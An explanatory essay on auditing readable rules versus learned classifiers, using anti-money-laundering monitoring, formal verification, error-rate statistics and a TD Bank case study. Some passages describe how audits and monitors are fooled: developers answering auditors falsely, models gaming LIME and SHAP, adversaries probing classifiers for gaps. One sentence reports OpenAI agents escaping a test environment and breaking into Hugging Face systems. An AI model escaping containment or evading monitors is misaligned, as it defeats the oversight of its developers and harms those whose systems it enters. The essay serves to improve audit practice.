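# Readable rules and learned classifiers under regulatory audit

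## Two kinds of safeguard and what it means to audit them

Banks, brokers, machine makers and AI companies all use automated safeguards, which regulators often call controls, to block, limit or flag actions without waiting for a person to look at them. For example, a bank's software flags a transfer that resembles money laundering, and a broker's software refuses an order that is far too large. Some safeguards apply conditions that people wrote, while others sort cases by patterns that a training program found in past examples. A written condition looks much easier to check than a pattern spread over thousands or millions of numbers, so regulators may want to demand written rules wherever a firm relies on learned patterns. Whether that demand makes sense depends on what auditors can learn about each kind of safeguard and on what each kind misses.

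### One task done both ways

US banks have to watch accounts for suspicious activity. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance for the examiners who check that they do, lists staff referrals, manual review of transactions and automated surveillance as the usual methods, alone or combined. (The FFIEC is a council of US financial regulators, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main anti-money-laundering law.)

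Suppose a bank's software applies a written rule that flags any account taking in more than $8,000 in cash over five consecutive days. A student who deposits $3,000 each on Monday, Wednesday and Friday triggers an alert, while one who deposits $2,500 on each of those days does not. Anyone can work this out from the rule without running the software.

Another bank might gather 40,000 old cases that its investigators judged suspicious or harmless, and describe each by a few hundred figures, such as the amounts, the hour, the age of the account, and how the customer compares with similar customers. A training program then adjusts the classifier's weights, a large set of internal numbers, until its output agrees with the investigators' verdicts as often as possible. The finished classifier gives each new deposit a score between 0 and 1, and the bank flags everything above 0.8. The student with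 the three $2,500 deposits may well score 0.9, perhaps because the account is two months old and the money goes abroad each evening. But no one wrote that condition or can point to where the weights encode it.

The threshold is a rule-based control, a safeguard whose conditions people wrote out. The scoring program is a learned classifier, a safeguard that sorts inputs by patterns fitted to example data. Real systems mix the two. Even in the example, the cut-off at 0.8 is a written rule applied to a learned score. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) notes in its guidance *Automated Transaction Monitoring* (2021) that monitoring systems apply various rules and that many also adapt to past activity, trends or comparison with peers.

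### Deterministic, readable and hand-written

A safeguard is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. It is inspectable if a competent outsider can read it and predict what it will do for a given input. These are separate properties, though people tend to confuse them. Hand-written safeguards don't always have both, and learned ones can have at least one, contrary to what people tend to assume.

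A classifier with fixed weights is deterministic. It gives the same deposit a score of 0.83 today and next month, and an auditor can replay the case at will and still not know why the score is 0.83. The classifier stops being deterministic only if the bank lets it keep updating itself. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that any disclosure of the decision rule is then obsolete as soon as it is made. Written procedures can also be nondeterministic. For example, a tax office may pick some returns for audit at random so that evaders can never be sure of escaping. Even someone who fully understands that procedure can't predict which returns it will select.

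Training can also produce something perfectly readable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, or if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors at any age. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida, by searching for the list of rules that minimises

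(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of one more rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that is widely used in the US justice system and uses more than 130 factors. By contrast, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the vendor did not keep it secret. Rudin therefore distinguishes "black box" models that are too complicated for anyone to follow from those that are simply proprietary. Disclosing a model addresses secrecy but does not make it less complicated.

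Hand-written rules can also become too complicated. A bank might accumulate 3,000 monitoring rules over fifteen years, including exemptions for some customers and rules that switch off other rules. Each takes a minute to read, but there are about 4.5 million pairs of them, and whether a deposit raises an alert may depend on several rules at once. Experienced readers miss things in far better conditions. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a severe flaw in widely used internet security software that went unnoticed for two years even though anyone could read the code. A regulator who wants safeguards that outsiders can follow will have to require that directly, because requiring hand-written rules does not guarantee it.

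### Who audits, and who gets to look

Kroll and colleagues quote a standard from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, that treats a software audit as an independent check that software and the process behind it conform to the applicable regulations, standards and specifications. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want a broader kind of audit for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Auditors would verify particular claims, such as how much computing power went into training, and evaluate the company's systems and practices against outside standards. The word is used more loosely in bank supervision, where an examination manual that the Florida Office of Financial Regulation has adopted treats "audit" and "independent testing" as synonyms.

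Several kinds of auditor do this work. An internal auditor belongs to the firm and can in principle see everything, but has a conflict of interest. A hired outsider is more independent but often has less access, a trade-off that *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes for AI. The firm under audit usually pays the outsider. A supervisor, such as a banking regulator, can use legal powers to demand documents. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU state designates to check products against EU law before sale. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts notified bodies among the external auditors of AI, and observes that outsiders do not find internal audits credible. Internal audit is also a problem in public agencies, where auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review, so *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) turns to inspectors general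 and the Government Accountability Office, a federal audit body, for a second review.

The auditor's role in AI is still poorly settled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI as part of larger systems, found that over half of the documents specified no auditor role and that most audits lacked an external, independent auditor. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits, so a company's statement that its classifier has passed an "audit" may not mean much without knowing who conducted it.

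Showing a safeguard to an auditor (inspection) differs from showing it to everyone (publication), and people arguing about "transparency" often blur the two. Publication reaches the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax returns: if the public knew which entries the authorities treat as signs of evasion, evaders would change those entries and the signs would become less useful. Rudin is sceptical of this defence of secrecy. She replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, and that a good credit score, for instance, should be one that people can raise only by becoming more creditworthy. That seems right for credit scores but is much less convincing for cash monitoring, where a launderer who learns of the $8,000 threshold can stay beneath it without becoming any more honest.

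Inspection avoids much of the risk of gaming because a bank can show its thresholds to an examiner without revealing them to depositors. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors in many industries already review confidential material and publish only their conclusions. The risk of gaming is therefore an argument against publishing rules, but it doesn't settle whether a regulator should require readable ones.

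### Conformance and adequacy

Conformance means that a safeguard does what its specification says. Adequacy means that following the specification would catch the harm it is meant to catch.

If the specification calls for adding up cash over any five consecutive days but the bank's software adds it up by calendar week, the software misses a customer who deposits $4,500 on Friday and $4,500 on Monday, and the safeguard fails on conformance. If the software adds correctly but launderers spread their money over ten accounts, which the specification never mentions, the safeguard conforms to its specification but is inadequate. Under FFIEC guidance, bank examiners look for both faults by sampling accounts to see whether a bank's processes are "adequate and effectively implemented".

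Either failure can be serious. In a conformance failure recounted by Kroll and colleagues, a radiation-therapy machine went into use on the strength of its manufacturer's claims, and a software bug let it deliver unsafe doses. Six accidents and three deaths followed. *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), by the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum, describes an adequacy failure. A regulator might forbid developers to use race as a variable. An auditor could confirm that a developer had complied, yet the tool could still discriminate through zip codes, which correlate with race.

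It is less clear what counts as the specification of a learned classifier. The weights don't qualify, since they only record what the training produced. The bank may have set a target, such as catching 90% of the cases its investigators would call suspicious, and an auditor can test the classifier against that target on a sample of cases. But the investigators' verdicts are a proxy for actual laundering. If the investigators never learned to recognise some method of laundering, a classifier could match their judgement perfectly and miss that method every time. The ten accounts exposed the same gap in the written rule, but a classifier has no sentence in which a reader might notice the omission.

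### Three answers

A regulator could require readable controls, set performance requirements without prescribing a technique, or give auditors deeper access to learned systems. A regulator could also combine these approaches, but their supporters start from different concerns.

Rudin worries that nobody can properly check a black box. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should deploy one when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Her proposal rests on the empirical claim that with structured data and meaningful variables, there is often no real trade-off between accuracy and readability. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, she reports, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset,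 while interpreting the results let the team correct the data and significantly improve its predictions. She rejects after-the-fact explanations of a black box as a substitute, because an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Complexity also makes clerical errors more likely. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake about 73% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

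In a later statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin limits the proposed ban to tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. This includes deposit records but excludes the text that users type into a chatbot. She grants that image, speech and language generation benefit from very complex models, though she thinks people can often build readable versions even there. Rudin wants readable models to replace black boxes, and her best examples are learned, so her argument supports hand-written rules alongside a classifier less directly than it may first appear.

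Coglianese argues in *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023) that machine-learning systems vary so much in construction and use, and change so often, that a regulator could hardly know enough to tell firms how to build them. A performance standard avoids this problem by specifying the outcome and letting the firm decide how to achieve it. It works where the regulator can state the outcome clearly and has the capacity to monitor it. Coglianese and Crum give the example of an AI-assisted car brake, which can undergo the same test as any other brake.

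But Coglianese doubts that many algorithms are like brakes, and asks how safe is safe enough, so he supports performance requirements only with reservations. Where they fail, he prefers management-based regulation, which requires a firm to search for its own risks, write procedures to deal with them, keep records and sometimes submit to outside audit. He concedes that these duties can become mere paperwork. He doesn't rule out fixed rules either. He and Crum allow that a regulation might require a set response to a well-specified risk, such as giving information about a crisis line when a user asks a chatbot how to commit self-harm.

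Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing a system only from outside is too weak for a rigorous audit. They distinguish three kinds of access: black-box access, where the auditor submits inputs and sees outputs; white-box access to the weights and internal workings; and outside-the-box access to documents, training data and internal test results. With black-box access alone, auditors can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and they cannot study a system's input and output filters separately from the rest of it. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system to pass them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access more favorably, as the minimum that any audit needs, because it is easy to repeat, still works when the model design changes, and shows how the system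 actually behaves. The two positions are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary for every audit without being sufficient for a rigorous one. But deeper access has practical limits. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible.

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that an automated process is fair. Even experts struggle to predict a program's behaviour from its code, and the code of a machine-learning system exposes only the training method, not the resulting decision rule. Disclosure is often unnecessary because an organisation can prove some facts about software that stays secret. Before any cases arrive, it can lodge a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its rule without revealing it. It can later prove that this rule produced each decision while still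 keeping the rule secret. The designers have to build this in from the start.

Such a proof establishes conformance to a rule, and Kroll and colleagues say plainly that following a rule consistently does not make it good policy. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued further in a reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. A proof of conformance presumably also cannot protect against a laundering method that nobody thought to include in the rule.

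## What an auditor can establish about a rule and about a classifier

An auditor can often check a written rule's conformance completely, sometimes with a mathematical proof that covers every possible input, but mostly has to estimate a classifier's error rates from samples. Those estimates hold only under conditions that are easy to forget. Measuring how much laundering a written rule misses requires the same kind of estimate, so the conditions matter for rules too.

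### Reading, testing and proving a rule

The simplest check is to read the code beside the specification. A careful reader would probably catch the calendar-week error in the earlier cash example. Omissions are harder to spot because the remaining code looks reasonable. *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017) lists eight kinds of fault in the rules that decide who may use which computer resources, including a missing condition, a condition that is always true, and a rule that was never implemented.

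Tests can find errors that readers overlook if the tester picks the right inputs. Errors in a threshold show up at its boundary. For the rule that flags more than $8,000 in cash over five consecutive days, an auditor would deposit exactly $8,000 in a test account and expect no alert, then deposit $8,000.01 in another and expect one. If a programmer wrote "at least" where the specification has "more than", only the deposit of exactly $8,000 reveals it. Two deposits of $4,500 on the first and fifth days should raise an alert, but the same deposits on the first and sixth days should not.

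An auditor needs a different test to find a condition missing from a rule. Suppose a bank should release a large transfer only if a manager approved it, the customer confirmed it and the account is over a year old, but the programmer left out the manager's approval. Transfers that meet all three conditions still go through correctly. The fault appears only when the auditor tries a transfer that meets the other two conditions but lacks the manager's approval.

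An auditor can also rebuild a bank's rules from their specifications and compare the alerts from the copy with those from the bank's own system. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, did this for several banks' monitoring rules and found that most worked as intended, as it reports in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). This is a good test of whether a system follows its specification, but if the specification omits a method of laundering, both the system and the copy will miss it.

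All these tests cover a finite number of inputs, and a formal proof covers the rest. A specialist translates the rules into logic and uses a program called a solver to search for a counterexample. For a rule that blocks any order above $50 million, the solver looks for an order above that amount that still goes through. It might find a $60 million order from a client whom another rule exempts. If it proves that no such order exists, the limit holds for every order anyone could enter, including ones designed to get around it.

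People already do this with Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in a piece of software. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a tool that turns two sets of rules into formulas and has a solver search for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. If there is none, the two sets are equivalent. Cedar's designers also proved properties of the language itself, for example that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. *Cedar* (2024) reports that carrying out the proofs exposed several bugs.

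However, a bank's old monitoring software may not be as easy to analyse as Cedar, which was designed to make analysis easy. A proof also covers only the part of the system that someone translated into logic. The HKMA found in earlier inspections that a few banks had failed to account for critical data when they changed their core systems, which can leave long gaps in monitoring. Even if a proof shows that the software flags every large deposit it receives, the bank can still miss deposits that never reach the software.

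### Why a proof leaves adequacy open

Checking conformance and checking adequacy correspond closely to verification and validation, as *Software is infrastructure* (2025) defines them. Formal proof is a method of verification, but Amster and Baker (2026) warn in *claimcheck* that a proof of something narrower than the author asked for is worthless even though it passes every check.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A musician wants to share an unreleased album and let band members download it. If the condition is only that the user's role is "band member", a member of any band can download the album. Every later proof will still succeed, because the software does exactly what the condition requires. *AutoCedar* relies on a reviewer, either a person or a language model, to catch the mistake before the proofs begin.

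Hu and colleagues suggest that an auditor test whether the requirements cover a rule at all by reversing it, for instance from "grant" to "deny", and repeating the checks. If everything still passes, none of the requirements depended on that rule. This can expose gaps between the rules and the written requirements, but the requirements themselves may leave out the harm. Even if the auditor proves that no order above $50 million goes through, a trader could do the same damage with twenty orders of $49 million. The auditor has to look at actual trading to find out how often that happens.

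### Counting a classifier's mistakes

An auditor can compare digital fingerprints of the files to settle whether the bank runs the same classifier weights that it tested, and can replay old deposits to settle whether it applies the 0.8 cut-off. But to learn whether those weights catch laundering, the auditor has to count the classifier's mistakes.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

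Suppose a bank takes 10 million deposits, one in 100,000 of which is laundering, and its classifier has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The rounded counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Precision is 95 / (95 + 10,000), or about 0.9%. Investigators have to review roughly 106 alerts to find one real case, even though both error rates look good. Harmless deposits are so much more common than laundering that wrongly flagging a tiny share of them produces far more false alerts than real ones. If one deposit in 1,000 were laundering, the same classifier would have a precision of about 49%. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little to a bank with a different mix of customers. Overall accuracy is even less useful, since a classifier that never flags anything would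 be right 99.999% of the time.

A written rule such as the $8,000 threshold also has a recall and a false positive rate, and nobody can work out either from its wording.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose an auditor runs 300 known laundering cases through the classifier and it catches every one. The miss rate is probably not zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n independent cases in a row is

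(1 − p)^n.

A classifier that misses a fraction p of a given kind of case will pass n independent tests on such cases with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. For n = 300, p is just under 1%, so a classifier that missed 1% or more of such cases would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. If the classifier passes them all, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%.

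Drug regulators use this "rule of three" when a trial records no cases of a side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests of AI models. By her exact calculation, a tester needs 299 clean results to support a claim of "below 1%" and about ten times as many, 2,995, to support "below 0.1%". Kaur also shows that a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would get through 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time, so a small clean test reveals little about rare failures.

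To measure a miss rate, an auditor needs all 300 cases to be harmful. If one deposit in 100,000 is laundering, an auditor who picked deposits at random would need about 30 million to collect 300 such cases. In practice the cases usually come from the bank's old investigations, so the test leaves out the laundering that nobody noticed, which is presumably harder to catch.

The cases also have to be independent. Testers often write a few dozen templates and vary the details, and a classifier that catches one version of a template tends to catch the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per template and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With 30 templates, ten versions of each and ρ = 0.1, the 300 tests count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If all the versions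 of a template always gave the same result, the 300 tests would count as only 30, and the bound would be almost 10%. Kaur cautions that using the reduced number in the formula is only a first approximation.

### Sampling what the safeguard let through

Below-the-line sampling estimates misses more directly. Reviewers examine a sample of cases that the safeguard did not flag and count how many it should have flagged. Banks in Hong Kong and the Netherlands use versions of this method. HKMA describes one bank where a learned model scores the monitoring system's alerts and automatically dismisses the low-risk ones. Staff check a sample of the dismissed alerts, and the bank tracks the share that the model dismissed wrongly.

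Misses are rare among unflagged cases, so even a large sample may contain only one or none. Suppose a bank has a million unflagged cases, and reviewers pick 500 at random and find one miss. The best single estimate is 2,000 misses in the million, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, or roughly 50 to 11,000 misses. If the bank had caught 1,000 real cases in the same period, its recall could be anywhere from 8% to 95%. If the reviewers had found no misses, the 95% upper limit would still be about 6,000, by the rule of three.

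A larger sample narrows the interval. If reviewers examined 50,000 cases and found 100 misses, the interval would shrink to roughly 1,600 to 2,400. At twenty minutes a case, that review would take eight people about a year. Banks can save effort by concentrating on cases just below the cut-off, which Sardine, a fraud-prevention software company, calls below-the-line testing. Suspicious cases there are good evidence that the threshold is too high. But this kind of sample provides little information about laundering that the classifier scores at 0.05. To estimate all the misses, an auditor has to sample cases from every part of the score range and weight each part properly.

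Both versions also inherit the reviewers' blind spots, so the miss rate they report may be too low.

### Cases unlike the tested ones

A bound on the miss rate applies to cases like those in the test. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the test cases to real ones, a clean result puts no limit on failures in use, because they may all occur in kinds of cases that the test hardly covered.

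Someone trying to evade the safeguard will look for the cases it misses. Suppose a classifier misses 0.5% of laundering deposits, all of them routed through small payroll companies. A launderer who discovers this can send everything through such companies, and the classifier will miss all of that launderer's deposits, even though its weights and test result haven't changed. This is one reason AI companies hire people to attack their misuse classifiers. The rule of three is hard to apply to these attacks, though. Kaur argues that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred.

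The data can also drift without an adversary, for example when a bank launches a new payment app. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small classifiers to detect lies by language models. They measured performance as the chance that a random lie receives a higher score than a random honest answer, so guessing would get 0.5. The classifiers averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds. More training data often made the second figure slightly worse.

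Written rules can also fail on cases they were not designed for. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 text-matching rules that block dangerous actions by AI agents (AI systems that can use software tools). The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections that the rules' developers had used to tune or patch them. They missed 52.9% in a third collection, which covered cloud computing and other matters the rules did not target. A proof that the software applied all 174 rules correctly would hold for all three collections, so it would not tell an auditor how many dangerous actions the rules miss.

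A classic way to estimate the chance that the next case will show a new type of failure is to divide the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of cases examined. If six types each appear once in 2,000 cases, the chance is roughly 0.3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. Its simulations draw cases at random from a fixed population, so they don't cover cases chosen by an adversary.

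The practical response is to keep testing. CBUAE's *Post-Implementation Testing, Tuning, and Validation* calls for running monitoring rules against past data to check that they remain effective. Srivastava's *R-BED* (2026) proposes giving every test result an expiry date and a record of the exact system tested, so that a change to the system cancels the results it affects. Nobody has yet shown that this leads to better decisions.

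### Adding a rule to a classifier

If a rule misses 40% of harmful cases and a classifier misses 5%, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that the pair misses 2%. That holds only if their misses are independent. In general, for miss rates m1 and m2, the joint miss rate is

m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2)),

where r is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. At r = 0 the second term vanishes and the pair misses 2%. At r = 0.2 it misses about 4.1%. So a correlation that sounds weak removes most of the benefit: the rule now catches only about 17% of what the classifier misses, instead of 60%. At r = 0.28 it catches none of it, because every case that gets past the classifier also gets past the rule.

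Yang measured these correlations on 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked. The rules missed 13.4% and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying the two rates. But two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, nearly five times the prediction. Across all pairs, the typical correlation was close to zero between the rules and a judge, and 0.34 between two judges. It rose to 0.43 for two judges if passing a case to a human counted as a miss.

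This is some of the best evidence for using both kinds of safeguard. However, Yang's data are too imprecise to establish that the rules and the judges fail independently, and no attacker was adapting to either safeguard. An attacker who knows the rules can write a harmful action that none of them matches, and may then need to fool only the judge. Safeguards with different designs can also have the same blind spot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in another alphabet, which filters on users' requests and on the model's answers may both be unable to read.

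Improving a rule does not necessarily reduce the number of harmful cases that get past both the rules and the classifier. Yang found that an extra set of rules for cloud computing cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. An auditor therefore needs to run the same harmful cases through both safeguards and count those that both miss.

False alarms add up when either safeguard can raise an alert. If their false positive rates are f1 and f2 and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2), which is nearly f1 + f2 when both are small. Suppose the bank with 10 million deposits adds a rule that misses 40% of laundering and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the misses are independent, the number of real cases caught would rise from 95 to 98, but the rule would add about 10,000 false alarms and precision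 would fall to about 0.5%. Whether three more cases are worth 10,000 more alerts depends on how serious the cases are and who has to read the alerts.

### What each level of access allows

An auditor who can only submit inputs and see outputs can still measure error rates, given enough cases with known answers. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries and computing power helped more than seeing inside a model when estimating how differently it treats two groups. They suggest this is because this difference depends only on the model's outputs. The same reasoning should apply to recall and false positive rates.

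Query access fails when the company gives the auditor false answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that a platform that changes its answers only for the regulator can easily fool an auditor who relies on public test data. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Their detector did no better than chance when it had only the model's yes-or-no answers, however many queries it used. It improved when it had access to the model's internal calculations, which are harder to fake consistently.

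Access to weights also makes the search for failures more efficient. Casper and colleagues explained in 2024 that an auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change in each input would move the output. In the bank example, the auditor could start from a laundering deposit that scores 0.9 and use those calculations to find a similar one that scores 0.79 and escapes. With only query access, the auditor would have to find it by trial and error. Auditors with the weights can also train the model further on a few examples to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. Weights are still harder to understand than a written rule, and Casper and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to analyze the workings of large systems thoroughly.

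Access to training data gives an auditor something closer to reading a rule. An auditor might find that none of the bank's 40,000 old cases involves false invoices, and could suspect a blind spot before running any tests. Casper and colleagues add that training data help auditors trace faults to their source and check whether anyone has planted harmful examples. Auditors can also check whether the test cases were in the training set, which would make the results look better than they should.

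Auditors often have much less access than this. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that most outside evaluations of AI models relied on queries alone. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation conducted after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Casper and colleagues argued that companies can protect their secrets without restricting access so tightly, for instance by letting auditors work with the full system in a secure room on site, much as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

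A company may offer explanations of individual decisions instead of deeper access. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a decision by altering the inputs and observing how the output changes. A dishonest developer can build a model that recognises these artificial inputs and behaves well on them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which both tools made a discriminatory model look fair. It also reports a theoretical result that, under natural assumptions about the explanation method, someone can construct cases in which the method cannot distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. Language models can explain their answers in plain words, but Casper and colleagues noted that these explanations tend not to match the reasoning behind the answers. An explanation can still suggest what to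 test next, such as whether the age of an account matters as much as the bank believes, but the auditor then has to run that test.

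## TD Bank: readable monitoring rules that left most transactions out

Most transactions at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, never reached its monitoring rules, so the rules could not flag them. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, to fail to file accurate cash reports, and to launder money. The plea documents describe the monitoring rules in unusual detail, so the case is useful for examining how much it helps when people can read a safeguard.

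### From a payment to a suspicious activity report

The systems that handle a bank's deposits, wires, cards and cheques send transaction records to its monitoring software, each with a code for the type of transaction. The software checks the records against scenarios, which are written rules with thresholds. One of TD Bank's scenarios flagged any personal account that received two or more wires or transfers totalling at least $10,000 within five business days. Each scenario applies only to certain transaction codes. If no scenario includes the code for cheques, a cheque for $500,000 raises no alert, however low the thresholds are.

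When transactions match a scenario, the software generates an alert for an analyst to review. The analyst closes it if the activity looks innocent and otherwise passes it on for investigation. An investigation may end in a suspicious activity report, which the bank files with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), a bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve money from crime, are designed to evade reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. It generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts that call for a report.

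Branch staff can also start the process by referring a customer to the investigators. A teller can notice things that may not appear in any transaction record, such as who is standing at the counter.

### What TD Bank's rules missed

TD Bank installed its monitoring software in 2008 with the vendor's ready-made scenarios and, according to FinCEN, did not consider whether they suited its products. The bank admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* that after about 2011 the software did not monitor transfers between accounts at the bank, most cheques, or any domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (ACH). The ACH network carries wages, bill payments and many app payments between US banks. From January 2018 to April 2024, the software did not monitor 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, a total of 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion.

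These figures measure coverage, not how much laundering the bank missed. Many of the unmonitored payments were presumably legitimate, such as wages and electricity bills. FinCEN identified about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that the bank failed to report accurately and on time, but that total includes only what investigators found, and some of those transactions did raise alerts. Neither the coverage figures nor this total can be used to calculate the recall of TD Bank's rules.

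The bank had about 40 scenarios for its US business. In its plea documents, it admitted that it added none from 2014 to late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN mentions a dozen new scenarios between 2013 and 2015, so the two accounts may disagree about the first two years. The plea documents deserve more weight here because the bank admitted the facts in them but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's order.

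Even when the software received the data, a scenario could be easy to understand but almost useless. TD Bank began offering Zelle, a person-to-person payment service, in April 2017. In 2020 it added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. The first generated an alert when roughly $10,000 came into a personal account over five business days, and the second when $9,000 went out. But customers could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days, so triggering the second scenario through Zelle alone would have required sending about 90% of that limit within a week. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these scenarios, though its customers made about 300 million Zelle transactions, worth over $75 billion, between 2017 and 2023.

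In about 2011, the bank also switched off its scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022. While they were off, a group posing as jewellery and precious-metals dealers deposited over $122 million in cash in one account without triggering an automated alert. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that one of these scenarios would have produced about 161 alerts on that account and another 271 on business accounts controlled by Da Ying Sze, whose network moved about $474 million through the bank.

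It is less certain that those 271 additional alerts would have stopped anyone, because they might have joined the same queue as the referrals from branches. Branch staff had already referred Sze's network to the investigators several times, and some alerts had fired. The team handling referrals was understaffed, and in August 2020 a manager allowed it to tell branches to stop sending new referrals about customers it already knew, unless their behaviour changed or continued beyond 60 days. Some branch employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity.

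Data errors caused further misses. In June 2023, about 7% of outgoing international wires listed "US" as the destination country, so scenarios for high-risk countries could not work properly on them. The bank thought the problem might be ten years old. An auditor could have proved that those scenarios followed their specification exactly without finding the data error.

### Who raised the gaps, and why they stayed

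Employees, internal auditors, consultants and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, all raised problems with the monitoring.

| Year | Who | Problem raised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Compliance staff | No monitoring of domestic ACH | An executive rejected their proposed scenario |
| 2013 | OCC | Inadequate procedures for developing new scenarios | Internal auditors found the same problem in 2020 |
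| 2015 | OCC | High-risk customers had the same thresholds as everyone else | Executives paused the project in 2016 and again in 2017, partly over cost |
| 2018 | Internal auditors | Outdated list of high-risk countries | Managers approved only changes that would not add alerts |
| 2019 and 2020 | A compliance employee | No monitoring of domestic ACH or cheques | The proposals went nowhere |
| 2023 | An outside consultant | The replacement software would cover many more transactions and raise more alerts | Executives saw at least four presentations on the difference but did not notify regulators |

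Cost was a major reason the bank did not act. Senior executives expected budgets to stay flat from year to year, which they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, although profits rose by about 26%. Every new scenario costs money to build and then generates alerts that someone has to read. One review found that adding all the high-risk countries to the cash-machine scenarios would increase their monthly alerts by more than 250%. The bank later estimated that the replacement software would require it to almost triple its compliance staff.

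Managers also delayed changes because of software work. The bank froze changes to its scenarios during an upgrade that ran from late 2016 to the end of 2019. It then decided to replace the software and froze most changes again.

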